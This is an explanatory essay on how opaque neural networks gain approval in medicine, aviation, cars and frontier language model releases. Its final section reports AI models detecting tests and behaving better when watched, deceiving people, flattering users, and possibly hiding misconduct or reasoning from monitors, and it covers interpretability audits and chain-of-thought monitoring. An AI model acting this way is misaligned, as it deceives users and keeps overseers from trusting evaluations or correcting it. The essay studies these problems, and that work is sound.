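Most AI devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which the developer shows that a product is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. A new network can qualify by comparison with an older one that never went through a trial. Developers usually support their devices with accuracy tests on past data. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 AI devices, which found that 6% had been involved in recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance.

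The census probably undercounts the evidence. The researchers found trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, some of which they could not open in full, and did not search for unregistered studies. They seem to have missed MASAI, since they list no trial held in a single country outside the United States, although one trial's location was unknown. They also did not compare these devices with devices without AI, so the figures do not show that the FDA is more lenient towards AI.

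Even if the true number of trials were several times higher, most authorised devices would still lack one, so trials cannot be the main reason that American medicine accepts opaque networks for reading images. A large part of the explanation is probably that radiologists can check the scans themselves, but this protects patients better with some devices than with others. A radiologist can look again at a suspicious spot on a mammogram, but she cannot tell by eye whether a program has correctly estimated from a CT scan how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow to the heart. She then has to rely on how the program performed in testing, so patients have more reason to want a trial.

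### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals can also adopt a poor model widely before outsiders have tested it. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic record systems, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the model was part of Epic's record platform. Hundreds of US hospitals used it.

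In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. This means the model would give a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported a much better result.

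The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, yet it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. In a hospital with 1,000 patients, 70 of whom develop sepsis, it would raise alerts for about 180. Only about 23 of them would have sepsis, and the model would miss the other 47 cases. A nurse who found that seven out of eight alerts were false might reasonably start to ignore them.

Epic disputed the findings, and some hospitals reported success with the model. One of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not meaningful to patients (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than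 guessing, to 0.83.

Epic's model was a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs as a scorecard does and converts the total into a probability. The penalty is a training rule that discourages large weights. Epic's staff could have used the weights to trace how the model reached any score, so it was not opaque in the strict sense.

Secrecy probably did contribute, because Epic kept the model proprietary. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that one fault may have been the model's use of antibiotics as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model could raise its risk score after a doctor had noticed the problem. This shortcut improves test results without giving anyone an earlier warning. A doctor who saw the list of inputs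 could have questioned the inclusion of antibiotics without knowing the model's weights.

The bigger failure was in validation. A list of inputs might have made a hospital suspicious, but the hospital could not have learned from it that the model would miss two-thirds of its sepsis patients. Epic had tested the model, but against a definition of sepsis that the Michigan researchers rejected. Hospitals needed to test it on their own patients, using a definition their doctors accepted, and check whether the warnings came early enough to help.

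Epic's second version, released in 2022, supports this reading. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees and are usually much harder for a person to follow than a logistic regression. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version, though harder to understand, did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

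Complexity may not have caused the improvement, because Epic had also addressed earlier criticisms of its methods, and each health system had adjusted the new model using its own past patients. The way the researchers identified sepsis may also have inflated the model's measured performance. They counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and tests for infection, and an alert could have prompted those orders.

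The new version still needs local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to handle roughly 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives.

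### What hospitals and clinicians ask for

Clinicians who have studied these models mostly ask for evidence of performance. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to test the sepsis model on their own patients before using it, to silence repeated alerts, and to plan how staff will tell real cases from false alarms. They do not ask Epic to explain individual scores. The European panel likewise supports AI-assisted mammography because of its effects on cancer detection, workload and false positives, without requiring anyone to explain how the network analyzes a scan.

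A hospital could follow the advice on sepsis by running the model for a few months without showing staff its scores. It would record the scores and later compare them with the cases that occurred. It could then choose a threshold that caught enough cases without sending nurses more alerts than they could answer. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that hospitals keep an approved list of AI tools, as many do for drugs, and track how each tool performs over time.

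Clinicians may want more than this when they use a model on a particular patient. A nurse deciding whether to wake a doctor might act faster if the alert mentioned a falling blood pressure that she could check at the bedside. To meet the FDA's fourth criterion, software should show patient-specific facts like this one, but a sepsis alarm is too urgent to qualify for the exemption whatever facts it displays.

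These recommendations come from researchers, specialists and a regulator, who may care more about testing than a busy hospital manager does. According to Wong and colleagues, health systems commonly install sepsis models without testing them on their own patients. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations, with a total of 731 hospitals, were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study. Their reasons are not public, but a tool that comes with the record system is easy to start using, and replacing it takes work.

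## How are opaque networks approved for aircraft and cars?

A regulator must accept the evidence that new flight software is safe before it can be used to carry passengers. American car makers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator usually steps in only if a vehicle turns out to be dangerous. Neural networks cause much more trouble for aircraft approval, which depends partly on showing why each piece of a program is there.

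### Tracing code to requirements

Aviation regulators grade software by what could happen if it failed. Level A covers failures that could be catastrophic, such as losing control of an airliner, and level D covers minor ones. Developers must supply more evidence when the possible failure is more severe.

Under the main standard for aircraft software, called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe, developers link requirements to code and code to tests. Suppose an alarm is required to sound if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. An engineer can point to the lines that check the altitude and the wheels, and to the tests that run those lines. If a reviewer finds code that serves no requirement, the developer must justify or remove it, since it might do something nobody intended. Testers also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run, because the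 rest could contain faults.

A trained network breaks this chain in several places, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Its behaviour comes from examples rather than written requirements, and engineers cannot identify which weights carry out a particular requirement. Coverage becomes useless as a measure, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test can score 100%. The network may also behave slightly differently when developers move it from the powerful computers used for training to the small ones on an aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that an industry review of existing standards, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, concluded that traditional methods were not enough on their own for machine learning.

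Opacity causes only some of this. Even if engineers understood every weight in a network that spots other aircraft on camera, they could not write a complete requirement for it, because nobody can list what an aircraft looks like from every angle and in every light.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a substitute called learning assurance. EASA's March 2024 concept paper describes it as planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The network must meet its requirements, and it must work on new data and in all foreseeable conditions.

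The developer of the camera network would first define its operating conditions, such as daylight flight above a certain height. The training data would have to be correctly labeled and represent those conditions without serious gaps. The developer would then test the network on separate data, estimate how much worse it could do on unseen cases, and check that a little glare or noise did not change its answers. Finally, the developer would freeze the network, record which data and training run produced it, and show that it still worked on the aircraft's computer. An auditor could trace the finished network back to its data, but could not trace each requirement to particular weights.

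EASA also asks for explainability, which it defines as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need a detailed account, while a pilot needs something she can use in the time available. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention that a developer might use heatmaps, for example, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network.

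These objectives do not exclude opaque networks. EASA wants developers to open the black box "as much as practicable", but accepts that this may not always be possible. Developers must then deal with the remaining risk through other safeguards, such as a conventional program that blocks any instruction outside safe limits. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes transparency and explainability as information about a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. As with the FDA's fourth criterion, a developer could supply much of this information for an opaque network.

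The 2024 paper is stricter about where developers may use networks. EASA said it would initially accept no machine learning in components at level A or B, and would not let developers assign a network a lower level just because it was one part of a larger system. A conventional program with the same test record could qualify for level A, so the difference in treatment matters by the equal-accuracy test. EASA says it set these limits because it has little operational experience with such systems and because methods of meeting some of the hardest objectives do not yet exist. It plans to revisit the limit on levels A and B as experience grows.

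### What regulators have approved so far

European rules on AI in aviation are still in draft. EASA published its first formal proposal in November 2025, partly in response to the AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft update of the concept paper that adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations with no person present. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) are writing an industry standard for machine learning, which they aimed to publish in June 2026.

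In the meantime, developers can seek approval project by project. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers this route, and one of its first cases was a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computing power. Collins chose this function as a trial because it is level D and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The company gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process, along with test results. The two then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA approved a paper recording the method.

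Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, do not list explanations of individual recommendations among the evidence. Pilots could already check a suggested altitude against their fuel, the weather and instructions from air traffic control.

A more demanding case is PilotEye, a camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean and the American firm Avidyne that looks for other aircraft. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) reports that the developers were seeking level C approval from the FAA and EASA. By June 2025 they had completed two of four audits and expected a certificate by the end of the year. That October, the pilots' association AOPA reported a prediction that Daedalean's traffic detection would probably be civil aviation's first safety-critical product based on machine learning. PilotEye supplements existing traffic-avoidance systems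 and also looks for hazards such as birds, gliders and parachutes. If PilotEye misses a glider, the pilot can still spot it, although automation bias might make her look less carefully.

### What a proof can establish about ACAS Xu

Engineers can sometimes prove that a network will never do a certain thing, even if they cannot explain its behavior. The best-known example involves prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. The original design looks up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for older aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks, together taking up less than three megabytes, to imitate the table. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance between the two aircraft and their speeds, and scores five options: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, strong left,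 weak right and strong right.

Earlier developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the networks accept any distance or speed within their range, so simulation always leaves untested values between the tested ones. *Reluplex* (2017) presents a method that can cover all these values at once.

Formal verification relies on the simplicity of each neuron, which outputs its total if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a network takes one input x and adds the outputs of two neurons, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The requirement is that the result never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. If x is positive, the second neuron outputs zero and the result is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron outputs zero and the result is −x, which is also at most 1. If x is zero, so is the result. This proves that the requirement holds for infinitely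 many inputs without testing each one.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons, so there could be up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of "on" and "off", far too many to check separately. Reluplex searches for an input that would break the requirement, and splits the problem into cases only when it cannot settle a neuron any other way. After splitting on about a tenth of the neurons, it could often settle the rest without further splits. If it covers every case and finds no such input, the requirement holds.

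| Requirement | Networks that met it | Networks that broke it | Search ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Always score "clear of conflict" as a fairly good option when the intruder is distant and much slower | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Never score "clear of conflict" as the worst option in similar conditions | 1 | 35 | 0 |
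| Never advise a strong turn when the vertical gap is large | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The developers decided that the 35 failures were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. A person still had to decide which requirements mattered. The calculations also used rounded arithmetic, with checks to keep the errors small, so they did not quite provide a mathematical guarantee.

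A larger gap is that these requirements cover only individual pieces of advice, while avoiding a collision takes a series of them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that obeys instantly and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. They worked backwards, second by second, from every position in which the two aircraft were dangerously close, to see whether the networks' advice could have led there from a safe distance.

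The search usually took less than a minute to find a case where the network's advice led to a near-collision. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turned it back into danger. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180°. The two angles describe the same direction but are far apart as numerical inputs to the network. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause, so the search gave engineers a specific problem to fix without having to interpret the network's weights.

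Random testing was much less effective. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters. The batches averaged about 17 near-collisions when both aircraft stayed at the same height, but only 0.07 when the height difference was changing, so most of those batches had none. A developer who ran one such batch would probably have concluded that the networks were safe in those encounters.

Bak and Tran could prove safety only under narrower conditions. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, which left a finite number of cases to check, and required the drone to fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It applies only to the rounded version of the system, and only if the assumptions about sensors and steering hold. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance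 Systems* (2019) had earlier verified two simplified systems modelled on the same family.

These methods suit networks with a handful of inputs that engineers can describe in feet and degrees. Researchers are extending them. For example, *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts Reluplex to convolutional networks like the one in the MASAI trial. But a camera image has thousands or millions of inputs. A proof also needs an exact requirement, and "the image contains a glider" is much harder to write as a formula than "the intruder is within 2,000 feet."

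### How much testing would be enough?

Without a proof or a traceable design, a developer could try to show that a network is safe by running it for long enough without a failure. If the network fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n trials without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

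For failures that could destroy an airliner, regulators typically want a rate below one in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, a developer would need three billion hours without such a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years. Testing alone is just as impractical for conventional software, which is one reason regulators examine how developers write it. If developers cannot trace a network's weights to requirements, regulators lose evidence that flight testing cannot realistically replace.

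Cars have an easier target because people drive much less safely than airliners fly. In a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A company whose cars drove that far without a death would have shown only that they are probably no worse than human drivers. A single death raises the 3 to about 4.7 and the required distance to about 435 million miles.

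The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future use. Miles driven in sunny Phoenix are weak evidence of how a car will handle snow in Boston. Trials of a thousand cars running the same network may not be independent, because the cars can all make the same mistake on the same foggy morning. The calculation also assumes that the system does not change. Strictly, each software update restarts the count unless the company can show that the earlier miles are still relevant. That is easier if engineers know what the update changed, but a retrained network may behave differently in situations unrelated to the reason for retraining.

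### How driving systems reach the road

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve the vehicles before sale. The standards cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but they include no general driving test for software. A company can therefore sell a car that uses a neural network to drive without explaining the network to NHTSA. States can add their own conditions, such as California's permits for testing and operating driverless cars.

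NHTSA's main power comes after cars are on the road. Companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving, and the agency can investigate defects and order recalls. In 1975 a federal appeals court held, in a case about truck wheels made for General Motors, that the government could establish a defect from a record of failures without identifying the engineering fault behind them. By the same reasoning, NHTSA could act against a network that nobody could explain, but only after failures had occurred.

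Europe, Japan and many other countries use type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle design before sale. They apply shared regulations written through the United Nations. Regulation 157, which dates from 2020, was the first for a car that takes over the driving. It originally covered slow motorway traffic, and later amendments allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h. It specifies how the car must behave, for instance when another vehicle cuts in, and requires the authority to test the car and audit the manufacturer's safety work.

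In January 2026 a UN working party agreed on a draft regulation covering automated driving more broadly and sent it to its parent body for a vote scheduled for June. The draft relies on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for the conditions it will meet. Manufacturers would also need a safety management system and would have to monitor their vehicles in use. A parallel text is meant for countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. As with learning assurance, an opaque network can pass if the supporting evidence is good enough.

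### When a driving network fails

Early self-driving cars divided the work among separate modules. One identified objects, another predicted where they would go, a third planned a path and a fourth controlled the steering and brakes. The module that identified objects was usually a neural network, but engineers could read the information that passed between the modules.

This helped investigators after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact as she pushed a bicycle across the road. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and continued to switch. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it never recognized that she was crossing. The investigators could not have explained why the network mistook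 her for a vehicle, but they didn't need to in order to find the design faults. The software should have kept her earlier positions however it classified her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

Newer systems increasingly use end-to-end learning, in which one network is trained to turn camera images into driving commands. Tesla said the version of its driver-assistance software released widely in 2024 replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with neural networks. Such a network can learn behavior that programmers would struggle to write down, such as how far to edge out at a blind junction. But if the car hits someone, there may be no intermediate record, such as the label "bicycle", to show where the error occurred. Some developers keep part of the older structure. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has described a system whose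 parts are trained together but which still represents objects explicitly and uses a separate layer to check each planned path.

No recall appears to have depended on a company admitting that it could not explain its network. The nearest recent case may be Waymo's recall of about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025, after its taxis drove past stopped school buses. Waymo had already updated the software, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations. The public record does not establish whether opacity was why the earlier fix fell short, since conventional software can also need several attempts. But a company that retrains a network must test it around many buses because it cannot read the change the way a programmer can read a revised rule. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's software over a similar problem, after reports of cars running red lights.

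### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo has the most detailed public evidence that a driverless system is safer than people. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and human crashes from police records in the same areas. They excluded freeways from the human figures because Waymo's passenger service did not yet use them, and adjusted the figures for the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. They counted every crash that involved a Waymo, whoever caused it.

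Waymo's taxis had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious or fatal injury than the human benchmark, and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. Waymo later reported a reduction of about 90% in serious crashes, based on 127 million miles to September 2025.

The difference is so large that chance or a slightly wrong benchmark is unlikely to explain all of it. Still, Waymo chose the methods for the comparison, although the crash reports are public and outsiders can check much of the work. Police records miss some minor human crashes, and correcting for this takes guesswork. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars with poor brakes, so Waymo may have a smaller advantage over a sober person in a new car. The figures also combine many versions of the software and do not cover freeways, where Waymo began carrying the public in November 2025.

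Waymo's 127 million miles are too few to show whether its taxis cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the RAND report's national rate, human drivers would have had about 1.4 deaths over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-four chance of none. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. We can tell that the Waymo was not to blame without understanding its neural network, but a death rate that includes every crash treats this one the same as a crash the network caused.

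## Does opacity affect the release of the most capable language models?

A language model may behave differently in a test than in use, because test prompts often contain signs that they come from a tester, and the model can respond to those signs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 contrasts this with a crash test, in which a car behaves the same way as it does on the road. If a model does behave differently when it detects a test, good test results don't establish how it will behave in use, and its developer has more reason to want to know how it works inside.

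No major developer has publicly said that it delayed, limited or cancelled a release because it could not understand the model. Developers that held models back have cited the models' capabilities or observed behavior. Some developers now include interpretability findings in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, but those findings have not visibly changed a release decision.

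### Why developers have held models back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, which would use it to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic restricted access because the model was skilled at hacking. A developer that understood every weight in an equally skilled model would have had the same reason to restrict it, so by the equal-accuracy test, opacity did not matter to this decision.

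Anthropic's next releases support that reading. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of one network. Anyone could use Fable 5, but safeguards passed queries on some topics to a less capable model, in under 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and went first to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers. The two versions are equally opaque, so Anthropic must have treated them differently because of who would use them and for what. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the newest pair.

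Developers have also acted on bad behaviour without first having to find its cause inside the network, as with American car recalls. In 2025 the testing group Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally, because it deceived people so often. Anthropic kept training the model and released a later version. That April, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of launch because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI's automated tests and live trials had looked good, although some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

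The closest thing to a restriction based on opacity is the set of safeguards that Anthropic applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, which included stronger protection against people seeking help with weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was capable enough to need them, but it could not rule this out. If engineers could read a model's abilities from its weights, they would have known whether the safeguards were needed. Opacity therefore indirectly affected the conditions of release, although better tests might have settled the question just as well.

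### Looking inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

The Sonnet 4.5 card also describes what Anthropic believed was the first pre-release safety audit to examine a model's internal activity. The researchers were worried because, in scenarios designed to tempt the model into bad behaviour, it often wrote that it seemed to be in a test and then tended to behave unusually well. Such remarks or refusals appeared in about 13% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, in which another Claude model sets up a scenario and plays the other parts. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed the same tendency.

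The model might also detect tests without writing anything about them. To check, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks one layer's activity into many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature gets a label based on the text that activates it, though here a language model wrote most of the labels. The researchers then compared an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one on the same scenarios. Features for fake, fictional or machine-generated text were among those whose activity grew most during training. For one set of scenarios, the researchers measured activity only on the prompt, so the model's own remarks about tests could not have caused the increase there.

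Another method exaggerated the difference between two versions of the model. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and the researchers replaced each score with

new score = final + α(final − earlier).

Suppose the final model scores the word "test" at 3 and the earlier one scores it at 1. With α = 0, the score stays at 3, but with α = 1 it becomes 5, so the exaggerated model is more likely to write "test". The exaggerated model did mention tests more often, and often sooner. This suggests that the final model's scores carried some of that information even when that model wrote nothing about a test.

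The researchers then checked whether these internal signals affected what the model did. They chose fourteen directions in the model's activity, ten of which were features from the autoencoder and four of which came from pairs of sentences. For example, they recorded the activity after "The following is a fictional scenario" and after the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional", and subtracted one from the other. To suppress a signal, they replaced a layer's activity h with h − cv while the model ran, where v is the direction and c is the strength. They set c by trial and error, because a small value changes nothing and a large one makes the model write nonsense.

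They tried this on 100 scenarios that gave the model a chance to act unethically, for instance by deleting evidence of its own misconduct.

| Model | Share of scenarios in which it acted badly |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, with random features altered | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, with one test-related direction suppressed | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model | About 11% |

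If a model takes no bad actions in 100 trials, the calculation used for flight hours would normally put the true rate at no more than about 3%. That calculation assumes the trials resemble future use, and a model that detects tests breaks this assumption. With one direction suppressed, the rate of bad actions was about three times that limit.

The 9% comes from the most damaging of the fourteen directions and does not estimate how Sonnet 4.5 behaves with real users. The suppressed signals may have carried information about ethics as well as about tests, which the researchers thought less likely but could not rule out. When they ran each scenario ten times on an earlier version of the model without intervening, the features predicted which runs would go wrong only slightly better than chance.

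Anthropic concluded that it needed more realistic tests and recommended that audits of this kind become a standard part of safety testing. But its account of the release decision rests on automated tests of what the model could do in areas such as weapons, hacking and AI research. The audit offered some reassurance, since Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than Sonnet 4 even with the signals suppressed. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have held the model back if the result had been worse. Orgad and colleagues cite the audit as an example of interpretability work that led to a concrete, tested action. The audit may well have changed how Anthropic designs its tests without affecting whether it released the model.

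### What later system cards report

Claude Haiku 4.5 followed a month later. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a passage from its system card about tests that tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. Haiku 4.5 often wrote that these scenarios were tests, so Anthropic no longer trusted them to represent real emergencies and chose not to publish the full results. It discounted this evidence and released the model on the basis of the rest.

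For Mythos Preview, the researchers looked for more specific signals. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of their methods, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and describes a way of estimating which features most influenced an output. A reviewer could use such features to notice attempted concealment when the model's text looks innocent. But Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, which testers can measure without examining the model's internals.

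Newer models seem to detect tests more often. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that the model appears largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally, but that this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal signs of a test were connected to a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that threshold, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

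The same critic objects that Anthropic says little about how those choices changed. A model might look safer in the tests than it is by refusing to join a fraud that it would have joined in real use, or less safe by playing along with a fraud because the victims seem fictional. The 43% figure could include both kinds of case. An experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5, with the signals suppressed, would help to separate the two.

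OpenAI and Google DeepMind have relied more on other evidence. For GPT-5's system card, published in August 2025, OpenAI used a monitor that read the reasoning the model wrote before answering. The monitor flagged signs of deception in about 2% of answers, compared with about 5% for an earlier model, o3. This is evidence about what the model wrote, which may differ from what it computed. Google's reports on its Gemini 2.5 models describe capability tests of whether the models could work out their situation and evade oversight. In January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported that simple classifiers reading Gemini's internal activity were helping to catch misuse. Those classifiers make a released model safer but don't explain how Gemini works.

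### Written reasoning as a partial view

Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. A monitor, usually another language model, can read these steps and stop an agent that appears to be planning something harmful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends the method but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. Developers could lose the ability to monitor models this way through decisions they make for other reasons, such as how they train a model.

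A model's written reasoning, like a post-hoc explanation, may not show how the model reached its answer, because the model can use steps it never writes down. Anthropic acknowledged in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card that it had no good way to decide when to trust a monitor that depends on this reasoning.

AISI expects the problem to grow. In May 2026 its researchers described in *Loss of Oversight* how oversight was likely to weaken, drawing partly on 25 expert interviews. In December Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. Recent models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that other methods cannot yet fully replace monitoring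 that reasoning.

Some of this opacity may result from developers' choices. *Red Alert*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), relays a report by The Information that OpenAI was experimenting with a technique that would make models reveal less of their reasoning. Marcus objected that it could make monitoring difficult or impossible. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds*, published in Lawfare, that developers should not make models more capable at the cost of making them harder to scrutinise. A developer that adopts such a technique places some value on understanding its models, but less than on the gain in performance.

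### Amodei's hopes and Nanda's doubts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for looking inside models in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that developers cannot predict or rule out tendencies such as deception and a desire for power in the models they train. A deceptive model might also hide the evidence that a behavioural test looks for. He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI that would reveal such tendencies and other weaknesses. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027. Amodei feared that very powerful systems might arrive before then, and thought it unacceptable for people not to understand how they work.

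Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, replied to this kind of hope in a May 2025 essay titled *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He did not think any known approach, including interpretability, would give high confidence that a very advanced model was safe. Interpretability tools make errors and leave many small details of a network unexplained. Researchers can discover a problem by finding a suspicious feature, but if they find none, they may have looked in the wrong place. Nanda still considers interpretability worth pursuing as one layer of protection among several, because it may catch problems that other methods miss.

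The two men disagree mainly about how reliable the tools could become in time. Anthropic's later audits support part of each view. The researchers could compare Sonnet 4.5's behaviour with and without signs of a test, which showed them something they could not have learned from an ordinary test. But they already suspected that the model detected tests, and knew roughly which features to look for. The features they found explained only a small part of its behaviour. An audit that began with no suspicion would be harder, and Amodei worries most about harmful tendencies that nobody has noticed.

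Orgad and colleagues argue that alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended) "cannot be fully established without interpretability". Nanda could agree and add that interpretability would not be enough to fully establish it. If both points are right, a developer would have to decide how much doubt to tolerate, as aircraft regulators do when they allow opaque networks only in less critical parts.

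### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in detail that doubt about the company's own models is tolerable. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning an ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing, and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour across the board. It also claims that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from less pervasive kinds of misalignment.

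No single piece of evidence for the second claim is that strong. Anthropic judges that its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely", and that other evidence, such as how it trained the models, makes it only "somewhat unlikely". Several such pieces of evidence can together make a strong case if they are independent. But one limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that models may detect tests more often than it believes. That would weaken the evidence from its tests of the current models, and probably from its experience with earlier ones too.

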